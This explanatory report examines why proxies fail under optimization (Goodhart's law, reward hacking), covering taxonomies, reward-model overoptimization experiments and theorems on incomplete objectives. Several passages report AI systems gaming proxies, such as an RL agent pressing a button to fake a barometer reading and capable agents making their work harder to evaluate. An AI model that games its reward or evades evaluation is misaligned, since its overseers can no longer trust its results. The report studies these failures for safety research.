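# Why proxies fail under optimization: missing variables or an intrinsic effect of strong optimization

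## The question and the two explanations

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. For example, schools use test scores to track education, and governments use gross domestic product to track welfare. Proxies often work well for a while, but when people or machines work hard to raise one, the thing it stands for may stop improving, and sometimes it gets worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called reward hacking. They disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the designers left something out of the proxy and could fix it by adding what was missing. The other is that any proxy anyone could write down would fail under strong enough optimization.

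In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that measures research success by the number of papers and sets out to maximize that number. At first research improves. But researchers have limited time, so they begin to sacrifice significance and originality, which the count does not measure, and eventually publish many variations of the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. A better count might also reward originality, or results that other laboratories can replicate. But *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a journal cannot know whether a study will replicate when it accepts the paper, so this information cannot enter the publication records that faculties use to make decisions.

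### Terms

The true goal is what a designer or institution actually wants; some authors call it true utility or true reward. The proxy is what they optimize in its place. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, who sort proxy failures into four types, give the reason for the substitution: a regulator has incomplete knowledge and so cannot act on the goal itself. The error is the difference between the two for a given option, so that

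proxy = true goal + error.

A paper that repeats an older one has a large positive error because it adds one to the publication count and almost nothing to knowledge. An attribute is a feature of the world that the true goal depends on, and an omitted attribute is one that does not affect the proxy. Originality is an omitted attribute of the publication count.

Optimization pressure is how hard someone optimizes the proxy. Researchers measure it by the number of options searched, the number of training steps, or the distance from the starting behaviour. Overoptimization is the range of pressure in which the proxy still rises while the true goal falls.

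Much of the evidence comes from AI systems, because experimenters can control the optimization pressure, and that work uses some specialized terms. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or simulated judgements to score outputs, and its score serves as the proxy. In some experiments a second, fixed network, the gold reward model, stands in for the true goal, so that experimenters can measure both the proxy and the goal. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n, in which the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares a policy's current behaviour with its starting behaviour, and it is zero when nothing has changed.

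### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, coined the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, after several countries' monetary targets had broken down. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In an account of its origin, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

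The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern drew on a chapter Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Later authors often credit her wording to Goodhart.

Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship, and Strathern's is about the quality of a measure. Neither mentions harm. Both would still hold if exam scores stopped distinguishing strong students from weak ones while every student learned more than before.

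### The missing-variable view

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism behind the missing-variable view in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), in a remark that later papers often repeat. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that "if one of those unconstrained variables is actually something we care about", then "the solution found may be highly undesirable". In the department, time is limited and an hour spent on originality adds nothing to the paper count, so a researcher who maximizes the count spends that hour on another paper.

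The missing-variable view holds that proxies collapse because they omit attributes that matter, and that some finite specification including those attributes would not collapse, however hard anyone optimized it.

Russell's "often" needs some defence. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that "it is not immediately obvious that this is true". If the optimizer drives the rewarded variables to values that would never occur naturally, the unrewarded variables probably go to extremes too, but they might not if the rewarded variables need only reach plausible values. On that reading, omitting a variable does damage when the target is also extreme.

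Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees "very little chance" that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave artificial settings such as the simulated Go board. Instead of a longer list of variables, he proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what the true objective is. So someone can accept that proxies fail because they omit variables and still doubt that anyone can list them all.

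### The intrinsic view

According to the intrinsic view, for any finite specification there is some level of optimization that makes performance on the true goal fall. In support, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can in practice translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, and that training adds errors of its own however good the specification is. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization itself.

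Taken literally, "any finite specification" is too broad. The rules of Go define winning in a few lines, and for a program whose only purpose is to win, those lines are the true goal. The claim has to be limited to goals too complex to write down, which are the goals its defenders usually apply it to.

It also needs an assumption about the error. Suppose every available option's proxy score is within ε of its true value. Then the option with the highest proxy score has a true value at most ε below that score. Its score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, which is at most ε below that option's true value. The chosen option is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however thorough the search. If ε is small, optimizing the proxy may lower the true value slightly, but not drastically.

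The argument depends on the bound holding for every option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes an error with a uniform bound across all feasible policies from one that looks small on tested examples but may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. Designers normally have only the tested examples. On the intrinsic view, some untested options have large errors, and a strong enough optimizer will find them.

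### The order of the quantifiers

The missing-variable view holds that there is a specification under which the true goal does not fall at any level of optimization pressure. The intrinsic view contradicts this, holding that for every specification there is some level of pressure at which the true goal falls.

But the evidence people usually offer for the missing-variable view supports only the weaker claim that for every *p* there is an *s* that holds up at *p*, not that a single *s* holds up at every *p*. In other words, every failure has a patch. This is compatible with the intrinsic view, on which no patch covers every failure, just as every whole number has a larger one even though no whole number is larger than all the others.

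Both claims can appear in the same paper without contradiction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically resolve them by modifying the objective. It also argues that an objective that values actions by their outcomes tends to produce catastrophe if it stays fixed once capabilities are sufficiently advanced.

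In practice, engineers fix these failures one at a time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two ways they do this. They revise what they reward, or they modify the learning environment by fixing a bug or enforcing a constraint they had left implicit. A successful repair shows that a particular failure could be fixed, which both sides accept, so it doesn't favor either explanation. The same is true of a long record of successful repairs if each came after the failure it fixed.

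The weaker claim is good enough if designers can rewrite the proxy as fast as optimization pressure grows, because they then never need a specification that is safe at every level of pressure. Neth considers a strategy of this kind, in which people optimize until the true goal starts to fall, stop, build a better proxy and begin again. But they must know whether the true goal is rising or falling, and they adopted a proxy because they could not measure the true goal well. The harm may also arrive late. Designers who must settle the specification in advance, or who cannot undo the first serious failure, need the stronger claim to be true.

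### Three outcomes and three baselines

People say that a proxy has "failed" in at least three different situations.

The mildest failure is a smaller gain than expected. A department that hires the candidate with the most publications selects partly for ability and partly for luck, so the new colleague will probably be better than average but not as good as the record suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of their four types and write that "it cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. They are right, but this doesn't support the intrinsic view as defined here, because optimizing the proxy still advances the true goal.

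Optimizing a proxy harder may also raise its score without changing how well the true goal is met, or it may make the true outcome worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and the strong Goodhart's law, respectively, and prove that which one occurs depends on how common extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to cases where the error is statistically related to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use "overoptimization" for both cases, applying it when further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", but the intrinsic view requires the harmful case.

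"Loss" means little without a baseline, as an example from Neth shows. The world has two nonnegative attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone, and maximizing it gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0.

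The table shows how true utility changes from two starting points, assuming the optimizer spends the unused resources on happiness before it gives up any beauty.

| Starting state (*x*, *y*) | Utility at the start | At the peak | At the end | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

The proxy, the resources and the final state are the same in both rows. The final state falls about 2.4 short of the best possible state, and it is also below the peak in both rows. Compared with the starting state, it is worse when the optimizer starts from (3, 3) and slightly better when it starts from (2, 2). Neth calls the shortfall from the best possible state "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the starting state "actual proxy loss". In this report, proxy collapse means a fall below either the peak or the starting level. A fall below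 the peak means that the optimization should have stopped earlier, while a fall below the starting level means that it would have been better not to optimize at all.

### What each view predicts

Suppose designers see a proxy fail under optimization, add the attribute it omitted, and then optimize the new proxy harder than they ever optimized the old one. We should expect an improvement at the old level of optimization under either explanation, but the two imply different outcomes beyond that level. If the missing-variable explanation is right and the proxy now includes every relevant attribute, the true goal rises and then levels off. If the intrinsic explanation is right, the true goal rises further than before and then falls again because of some other gap between the proxy and the goal.

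Neth's two-attribute world fits the missing-variable view. If beauty is added to the proxy with the right weight, the optimizer reaches the best state and stays there. But Neth defined that world to have only two attributes, and nobody knows how many matter for human welfare or good research.

One experiment will seldom decide between the views. The true goal may not fall simply because the experimenters didn't optimize hard enough, and even if it does fall, the proxy may still have been missing something else. A collapse would be clearer evidence against the missing-variable view if the proxy included every attribute but gave them the wrong weights or measured them with noise, since nothing would have been left out. The intrinsic view would become less plausible if a fuller proxy for a complex goal kept working under much stronger optimization than had made earlier proxies fail, provided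 that the experimenters measured the true goal independently.

How far the peak moves with each added attribute matters just as much to anyone who has to use a proxy. If one more attribute let designers safely optimize a thousand times harder, the intrinsic view could be true and rarely matter. If each attribute allowed only slightly more optimization, a complete specification might exist in principle and still be useless to people who have to build it by adding an attribute after each failure.

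## Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of proxy failure in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 forum post. In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant gave each mechanism a simple mathematical model and split several into subtypes. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it for the distinction between benign drift and optimization that searches for the gap between proxy and goal.

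In Manheim and Garrabrant's setup, a regulator (their term for the optimizer) accepts only options whose proxy score is above some threshold. A higher threshold means more optimization pressure. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from this selection alone. Causal failure requires the regulator to change something in the world, and adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals.

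### Regressional failure

Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant model this error as normally distributed noise added to the true goal.

The department that hires the candidate with the most publications will tend to overestimate that candidate's ability, since the record also reflects luck. Reading the papers or holding interviews would shrink the error without removing it. Even so, the candidate with the longest record is the best bet. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this. When the goal is normally distributed and the noise is independent of it and either normal or very small, the expected true goal keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. In their experiments on language models, however, the true score rose and then fell, so they concluded that either the noise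 was of some other kind or another mechanism was involved.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. Regressional failure barely meets their own definition, because when the noise is normally distributed, one more point on the proxy predicts the same gain in the goal at the top of the range as in the middle.

### What has to be added to noise

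In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth tried to build a model in which optimizing a proxy close to the goal gives a worse result than not optimizing at all, and found this surprisingly hard. Noise that is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size doesn't produce this result. Wentworth quotes an explanation from another forum member, John Maxwell, that the option with the highest proxy score will tend to have both high noise and a high true value. However, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds that hard optimization is unsafe when an independent error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

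Wentworth illustrates his alternative with the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to install. The count is a misleading guide to the shape of the mould, which affects both number and size, because a smaller mould gives more nails but worse ones. A proxy is safe if the factory's decisions affect the value of its output only through that proxy. The nail count doesn't meet this condition because the mould also affects value through the size of the nails.

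Even this isn't enough to cause harm. A randomly chosen starting mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking a mould that makes giant nails improves both their number and their size. Wentworth argues that real factories seldom start with such easy improvements available, because everyone agrees to changes with no downside, so someone has usually made them already. The remaining changes are trade-offs, in which more nails must mean smaller or weaker ones. If the factory was making too few nails, the true goal may still improve for a while, but managers who keep pushing for more will eventually pass the best compromise.

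A reader suggested a simpler version, which resembles Neth's world of happiness and beauty but limits the possible outcomes to a circle. Wentworth replied that people would trust such a proxy because, until the optimizer reaches the edge of the circle, it can raise the measured attribute without lowering the other, so the goal rises too.

As in Neth's world, adding the missing attributes with the right weights is a cure, provided that the list is complete.

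### Extremal failure

Optimization often reaches proxy scores far outside the range in which anyone has compared the proxy with the goal. Extremal failure occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal is different at those scores. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified form of it from limited data. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary.

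As an example of model insufficiency, suppose the true goal is *x* − *x*²/20 and the proxy is *x*. Measuring the goal at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0, 0.95, 1.8, 2.55 and 3.2. Over these points, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.997, and the straight line 0.1 + 0.8*x* passes within 0.1 of every point. But the slope of the true goal is 1 − *x*/10, so the goal peaks at *x* = 10 and falls afterwards.

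| *x* | Prediction of the straight line | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 5 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 24.1 | −15 |

The true goal peaks at 10 and falls below its starting level past 20. This happens without noise or a trade-off between attributes, so Wentworth's constraint is not the only way harm can arise.

The goal depends on *x* alone, and the proxy contains *x*, so no attribute is missing. The error is in the functional form, the formula that relates *x* to the goal. A statistician might call *x*² a second variable, since it would enter a regression as one. But if every wrong formula counts as a missing variable, the missing-variable view becomes true by definition and has no predictive value. The example doesn't support the intrinsic view either, because the short formula *x* − *x*²/20 is a finite specification that would stay correct under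 any amount of optimization.

An omitted variable and a wrong functional form are sometimes two descriptions of the same error. Suppose that *x* units of fertilizer leave salt in a field's soil that reduces yield by *x*²/20. An agronomist could say that the proxy ignores salt, or that yield is a curved function of fertilizer, and would recommend the same dose either way. The two descriptions lead to different doses only if something else, such as irrigation, also changes the amount of salt. The curve then gives the wrong dose, and the agronomist has to measure the salt.

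The repair requires the formula, which the example supplies but a designer with data only from 0 to 4 would have to discover. If each reading of the goal has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the designer needs about 140 readings, spread evenly over the five points, before the estimated bend is twice its standard error. Confirming the bend would still not show whether the goal eventually falls. The curve 10(1 − *e*<sup>−x/10</sup>) stays within 0.1 of the true goal from 0 to 4, but it never turns down, and at *x* = 20 it is about 8.6 where the true goal is zero. So a designer can have the right variable and know that the relationship bends, but still not know whether to stop at 10.

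Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. Suppose longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model then learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. They report seeing optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They also note that one can describe this failure as a proxy ignoring relevant features, so it fits two descriptions, as the fertilizer case does.

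The boundary version is harder to fix. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is faster than it was designed to measure. No amount of data from moderate winds would reveal this error. Adding a variable for whether the wind exceeds the boundary would fix the problem, but only someone who already knew about the boundary would think to add it.

### Causal failure

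A reading can predict an outcome without affecting it. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test of what happens when a learning system treats a predictor as a cause. A dog in Scotland wants to walk in the sunshine and can see a barometer. The barometer is a useful guide to the weather only because air pressure affects both, and no arrow connects the two in the causal graph.

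The barometer also has a button that sets it to "high". Pressing the button removes the arrow from pressure to barometer, since the reading now depends only on the button. The arrow from pressure to weather remains, and the weather doesn't change.

In Ashton's first experiment, high and low pressure are equally likely in each period. The barometer is right 90 per cent of the time, and the weather follows the pressure 90 per cent of the time. The chance of sun is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after a natural high reading, but 0.5 after a press. Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain, so its expected reward is 5.12 after a natural high reading and zero after a press.

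Ashton trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the pressure hidden. DQN learns from a stored pool of past experience. In all ten runs it learned to press the button when the reading was low and to go out without a coat when the reading was high, for an average reward of 2.05. When Ashton gave DQN access to the pressure, it learned to wait for high pressure and averaged 5.39. A2C learns only from its current behaviour. With the pressure hidden, it learned in all ten runs to wait for the reading to become high naturally, and averaged 4.15. Ashton suspects that DQN went wrong because its stored experience does not include the previous action, so it mixes natural high readings with the ones it produced itself.

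Adding a variable fixed this failure, but so did switching to a different learning method without adding anything. The dog's reward was correct throughout, but the algorithm had learned something false about how to earn it, so specifying the dog's goal more fully would have changed nothing.

Setting a proxy directly usually doesn't affect the goal, so the only loss is the effort and resources spent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe other cases in which the intervention does affect the goal. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill changes a common cause of two test scores. Both scores may rise, but the remaining differences in scores come mostly from other causes, so one score becomes a worse predictor of the other. They also argue that causal failure can happen without a mistaken belief. Someone who picks a windy area and fills it with windmills may slow the wind enough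 that the measurements used to choose the area are no longer accurate.

In a later essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim considers causal failures the hardest of the first three types to avoid. He thinks designers can handle regressional and extremal failures by limiting optimization and by checking results before moving into unfamiliar territory. He argues that causal structure is hard to learn even from randomized trials, because the trials would have to cover every combination of factors. One of his examples is killing birds to protect crops when the birds also eat other pests. Instructing an AI system to keep its impact small would not help here, since the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty model. Manheim presents these views as provisional. His point about trials is much weaker when the factors, unlike birds and pests, don't interact.

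Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi reach a related conclusion using a formal model in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They show that learning from data while ignoring the causal structure behind it can misalign the proxy and the goal. This can happen when there is a common cause, like Ashton's air pressure, and in two other causal structures.

### Adversarial failure

In the last type, someone else exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's first model of this type requires no incentives, only a second party who acts before the regulator does.

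Suppose a manager will hire the shortlisted applicant with the best test score, which reflects both ability and luck. The assistant who draws up the shortlist wants a friend to get the job. Friends and strangers are equally able and, on average, equally lucky, but the assistant lists friends who had lucky scores and an equal number of strangers who had unlucky ones. The shortlist looks fair because half the people on it are friends, but the manager will very probably hire a friend. In the regressional case, luck gave the hiring department no reason to choose differently, whereas here the assistant uses the same kind of noise to steer the decision.

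The second model involves a reward. In a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly invented, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Before the bounty, breeding was constant at zero, so the authorities could ignore it as a cause of dead cobras, and the number of dead cobras was a fair measure of progress.

The authorities could have added a variable by demanding proof that each snake was wild. That would have stopped the breeders until somebody learned to fake the proof. The authorities could not have learned from data collected before the bounty that they needed this proof, because people began breeding snakes only once there was a reward. People often adapt to a measure, and economists have a theory of how this affects policy.

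*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can respond to evaluation. If the agent only shifts effort towards whatever the evaluator checks, and the evaluator stays fixed, checking more things improves the outcome. A more capable agent might also make its work harder to assess, which would reduce how much the evaluator effectively covers, and each added check may then lose value after it is introduced. The paper presents this second case as a conjecture, not a proven result. If it is right, an evaluator facing such an agent would have to keep adding variables to make up for the value that earlier ones lose.

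### Structure, function and randomness

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents a later typology, from the research organization Convergence Analysis, that classifies failures by what the optimizer got wrong. It starts with what people change, the target they care about, and their measurement of it. A full causal diagram of these quantities includes arrows between them (structure), a formula that determines each quantity from those that point to it (function), and a probability distribution for whatever the formulas don't account for (randomness).

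People can be wrong about each of these. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help. That would be an error about structure. A safety planner who underestimates how often extreme accidents happen is wrong about the randomness. The goal *x* − *x*²/20 illustrates an error about the function, because the arrow from *x* to the goal is correct and only the assumed formula is wrong.

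The missing-variable view covers one kind of structural error, in which people leave an attribute out of the diagram. They can also draw an arrow that doesn't exist. Mateusz also asks when the error arose. People may have learned the diagram wrongly, it may have been right and gone out of date, or their own action may have made it inaccurate. More care at the design stage would fix a diagram that people learned wrongly, but it helps less if the diagram was accurate when they wrote the proxy down.

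Three of Garrabrant's four types fit Mateusz's categories. Causal failure becomes an error of structure, extremal failure becomes a special case of an error of function, and adversarial failure becomes one of several ways for conditions to change between learning and acting. Regressional failure fits less well. Mateusz treats its "noise" as a direct path from the action to the measurement that bypasses the target, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's model has only independent noise. The difference follows from how Mateusz defines failure. Something counts only if people would have acted differently had they known better, and the department that hires the most published candidate would have made the same choice.

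The two accounts also disagree about whether Goodhart problems require ignorance. Mateusz holds that they come only from ignorance or limited computation, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failure requires neither uncertainty nor a mistaken understanding. Both can seem right in the windmill example. A planner who knew that windmills slow the wind would build fewer of them and have nothing to regret, which fits Mateusz's view. But building them would still make the old wind measurements useless, so causal failure would occur even though the planner understood the effect.

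According to Mateusz, people with a complete causal diagram and enough computing power would never meet these failures, and an action seems to change the diagram only when the diagram leaves out a quantity. This only partly supports the missing-variable view, because a complete diagram needs much more than a list of variables. It also needs every distribution, a model of how other people will respond, and every formula over the whole range that optimization can reach. The typology gives no reason to think that such a diagram is finite for a goal like human welfare, or that anyone could learn it.

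### From mechanism to measurement

Neither scheme gives frequencies for its types. Manheim and Garrabrant say the four types often occur together, but they don't estimate how much optimization pressure it takes to produce each one.

Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to predict the outcome either. Someone who trusted the straight line would run into extremal failure on both of the curves that agree from 0 to 4, but on one of them the true goal only levels off. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify cases by where the true goal ends up as the proxy rises towards its limit, whatever the mechanism. In the case they call "no Goodhart", the true goal approaches its maximum, and in the strong case it approaches its minimum. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that people who evaluate AI systems should check whether each further gain in the proxy still brings a matching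 gain in the target, because a correlation between the two doesn't show that it does.

Gao and colleagues tried to infer the types of failure from a measured curve. For best-of-n, they found that the true score follows α*d* − β*d*², where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting behaviour. This has the same shape as *x* − *x*²/20. They took the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional failure, and expected extremal failure to account for most of β, the coefficient of the term that eventually lowers the score. But causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data, so they could not use the curve to tell the two apart. They also judged their models too weak for adversarial strategies. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), but they had to run the experiments to find α and β.

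## Proofs about proxies that omit attributes

Unlike a fitted curve, which describes only the levels of optimization pressure that somebody has tried, a proof covers every level, but only where its assumptions hold. The best-known proof about omitted attributes is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its setup, a person wants a robot to improve the world but can tell it about only some of the things that matter.

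### Omitted attributes end at their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute. True utility and cost both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed budget, and each attribute has a lower bound. The robot's proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and the robot moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

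By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

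Neth's example illustrates this exchange with a world of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, a budget of 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, and a proxy that counts only happiness. At (4, 2), the optimizer uses the whole budget and utility, *x* + *y*, is 6. Cutting beauty from 2 to 1 raises happiness from 4 to 4.17 but lowers utility to 5.17. Cutting beauty to 0 raises happiness to 4.25 and lowers utility to 4.25. The optimizer makes both cuts because any gain in happiness raises the proxy.

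The proof does not use true utility. Neth points out that it therefore also covers a proxy that people use only because it correlates with something they value. If the two compete for the same resources, optimizing the proxy drives the valued attribute to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

Russell wrote that an optimizer will "often" set unconstrained variables to extreme values. Under a shared budget it always does, provided that every attribute uses some of that budget. But if researchers could be original without spending extra time, for example, counting papers would give them no reason to stop being original. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how much optimization pressure can be applied to the proxy before the goal begins to fall.

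### How bad the final state can be

Driving an attribute to its minimum sometimes maximizes utility. Neth gives an example in which the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. With lower bounds of zero, optimizing the proxy leads to (0, 5). This is also the best state, because a unit of budget adds twice as much utility when spent on *y* as on *x*.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact, which here means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say loosely that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes "either infeasible or undesirable".

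Neth's world of happiness and beauty meets the condition because the budget keeps happiness below 4.33, so nobody can keep cutting beauty and making up for it with more happiness. The example with utility *x* + 2*y* does not, because one can give up two units of *x* for one of *y*, keep the same utility, have budget left over, and repeat the exchange forever.

According to the theorem, the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous, meaning that for any level of utility and any omitted attribute, optimization ends below that level if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. The main step of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those at or above the chosen level, which exists by compactness. From there, the robot can get a higher score by lowering the omitted attribute a little and raising an included one. No state at or above the chosen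 level has a score that high, so the robot must end up below that level.

The lower bound matters a great deal. The table shows where the optimizer ends in Neth's world if beauty can fall below zero.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the optimizer gains 0.07 units of happiness and gives up ten units of beauty.

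Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four must sum to at most 100. When the proxy in their simulation contains only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. But the harm is milder than in Theorem 2. The optimizer ends with about 7.07 in each measured attribute and zero in the others, for a total of 14.1 where the best possible is 20. Pushing diversity below zero wouldn't raise the proxy further, because the square of a negative number is positive and counts toward the limit of 100. The harm stays limited because the example doesn't satisfy the assumption that lowering an attribute always leaves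 more room for the others.

### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. It implies that optimization would do great harm if some omitted attribute could fall far enough, but perhaps none can. In the world of happiness and beauty, where neither can fall below zero, optimization lowers utility if it starts from (3, 3) but raises utility slightly if it starts from (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

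Neth also argues that the compactness assumption is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility never falls below some number, the set of feasible states with at least that utility includes every feasible state, and it is not compact because feasible states extend downward without limit. Neth replaces the utility *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(x+y)</sup>), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state and the optimizer's final state stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. This objection does not affect Theorem 2, since utility that has a lower limit cannot fall without limit. But the example undermines the use of unlimited loss as a general account of how proxies fail.

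Neth offers two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, optimizing the proxy then misses the best state. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a bargain that gave nothing to any of the omitted parties would be odd.

The condition can fail even when the omitted attribute matters. Suppose the budget is 2<sup>x+3</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy omits *x*. People value *x*, but increasing it uses so much of the budget that the best state has none, so the omission does no harm.

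Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that utility falls below its starting level. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance also distinguishes between starting at (3, 3) and starting at (2, 2), because the highest utility feasible without beauty is 4.25, which is lower than the utility of (3, 3) but higher than that of (2, 2).

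Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. By Theorem 1, the optimizer ends in a state where the omitted attribute is at its minimum, and Actual Balance is the condition that all such states are worse than the present one. Still, people can often judge whether the condition holds without knowing anything about the optimizer. Most researchers would agree that a department whose papers had no significance at all would be worse than their own, however many it published. The condition also requires only a ranking of states, so it applies to utility functions with a lower limit.

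### Freezing the omitted attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can work if another part of the setup changes. In their first remedy, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In Neth's world, an optimizer that holds beauty fixed stops at the peak of true utility, while the unrestricted optimizer continues past it and true utility falls.

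The robot has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by penalizing any change to the world, but a useful robot has to change something.

In the second remedy, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without a further assumption, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which never wastes resources and gives up an omitted attribute only to get more of an included one.

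The person must then choose which attributes to include in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, (∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>) / (∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>), where *C* is the cost. If the proxy contains the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, the robot moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 3 that, within some distance of the current state, every gain in such a proxy is also a gain in true utility.

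At (4, 2) in Neth's world, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the person tells the robot to maximize beauty. Utility rises from 6 to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), where the two sensitivities are equal. Maximizing beauty beyond that point lowers utility, which is back to 6 at (2, 4). If nobody intervenes, the robot continues to (0, 4.25).

The robot has a speed limit because it must stay within the region where the proxy still works until the next check. A robot that is twice as fast needs checks twice as often. The limit also tightens as things improve, because the safe distance shrinks as the gap between the sensitivities narrows. From (4, 2) the robot can go as far as (2, 4) before it has undone its gains. From (3.5, 3.12) it can go only to (3.12, 3.5), about a fifth as far.

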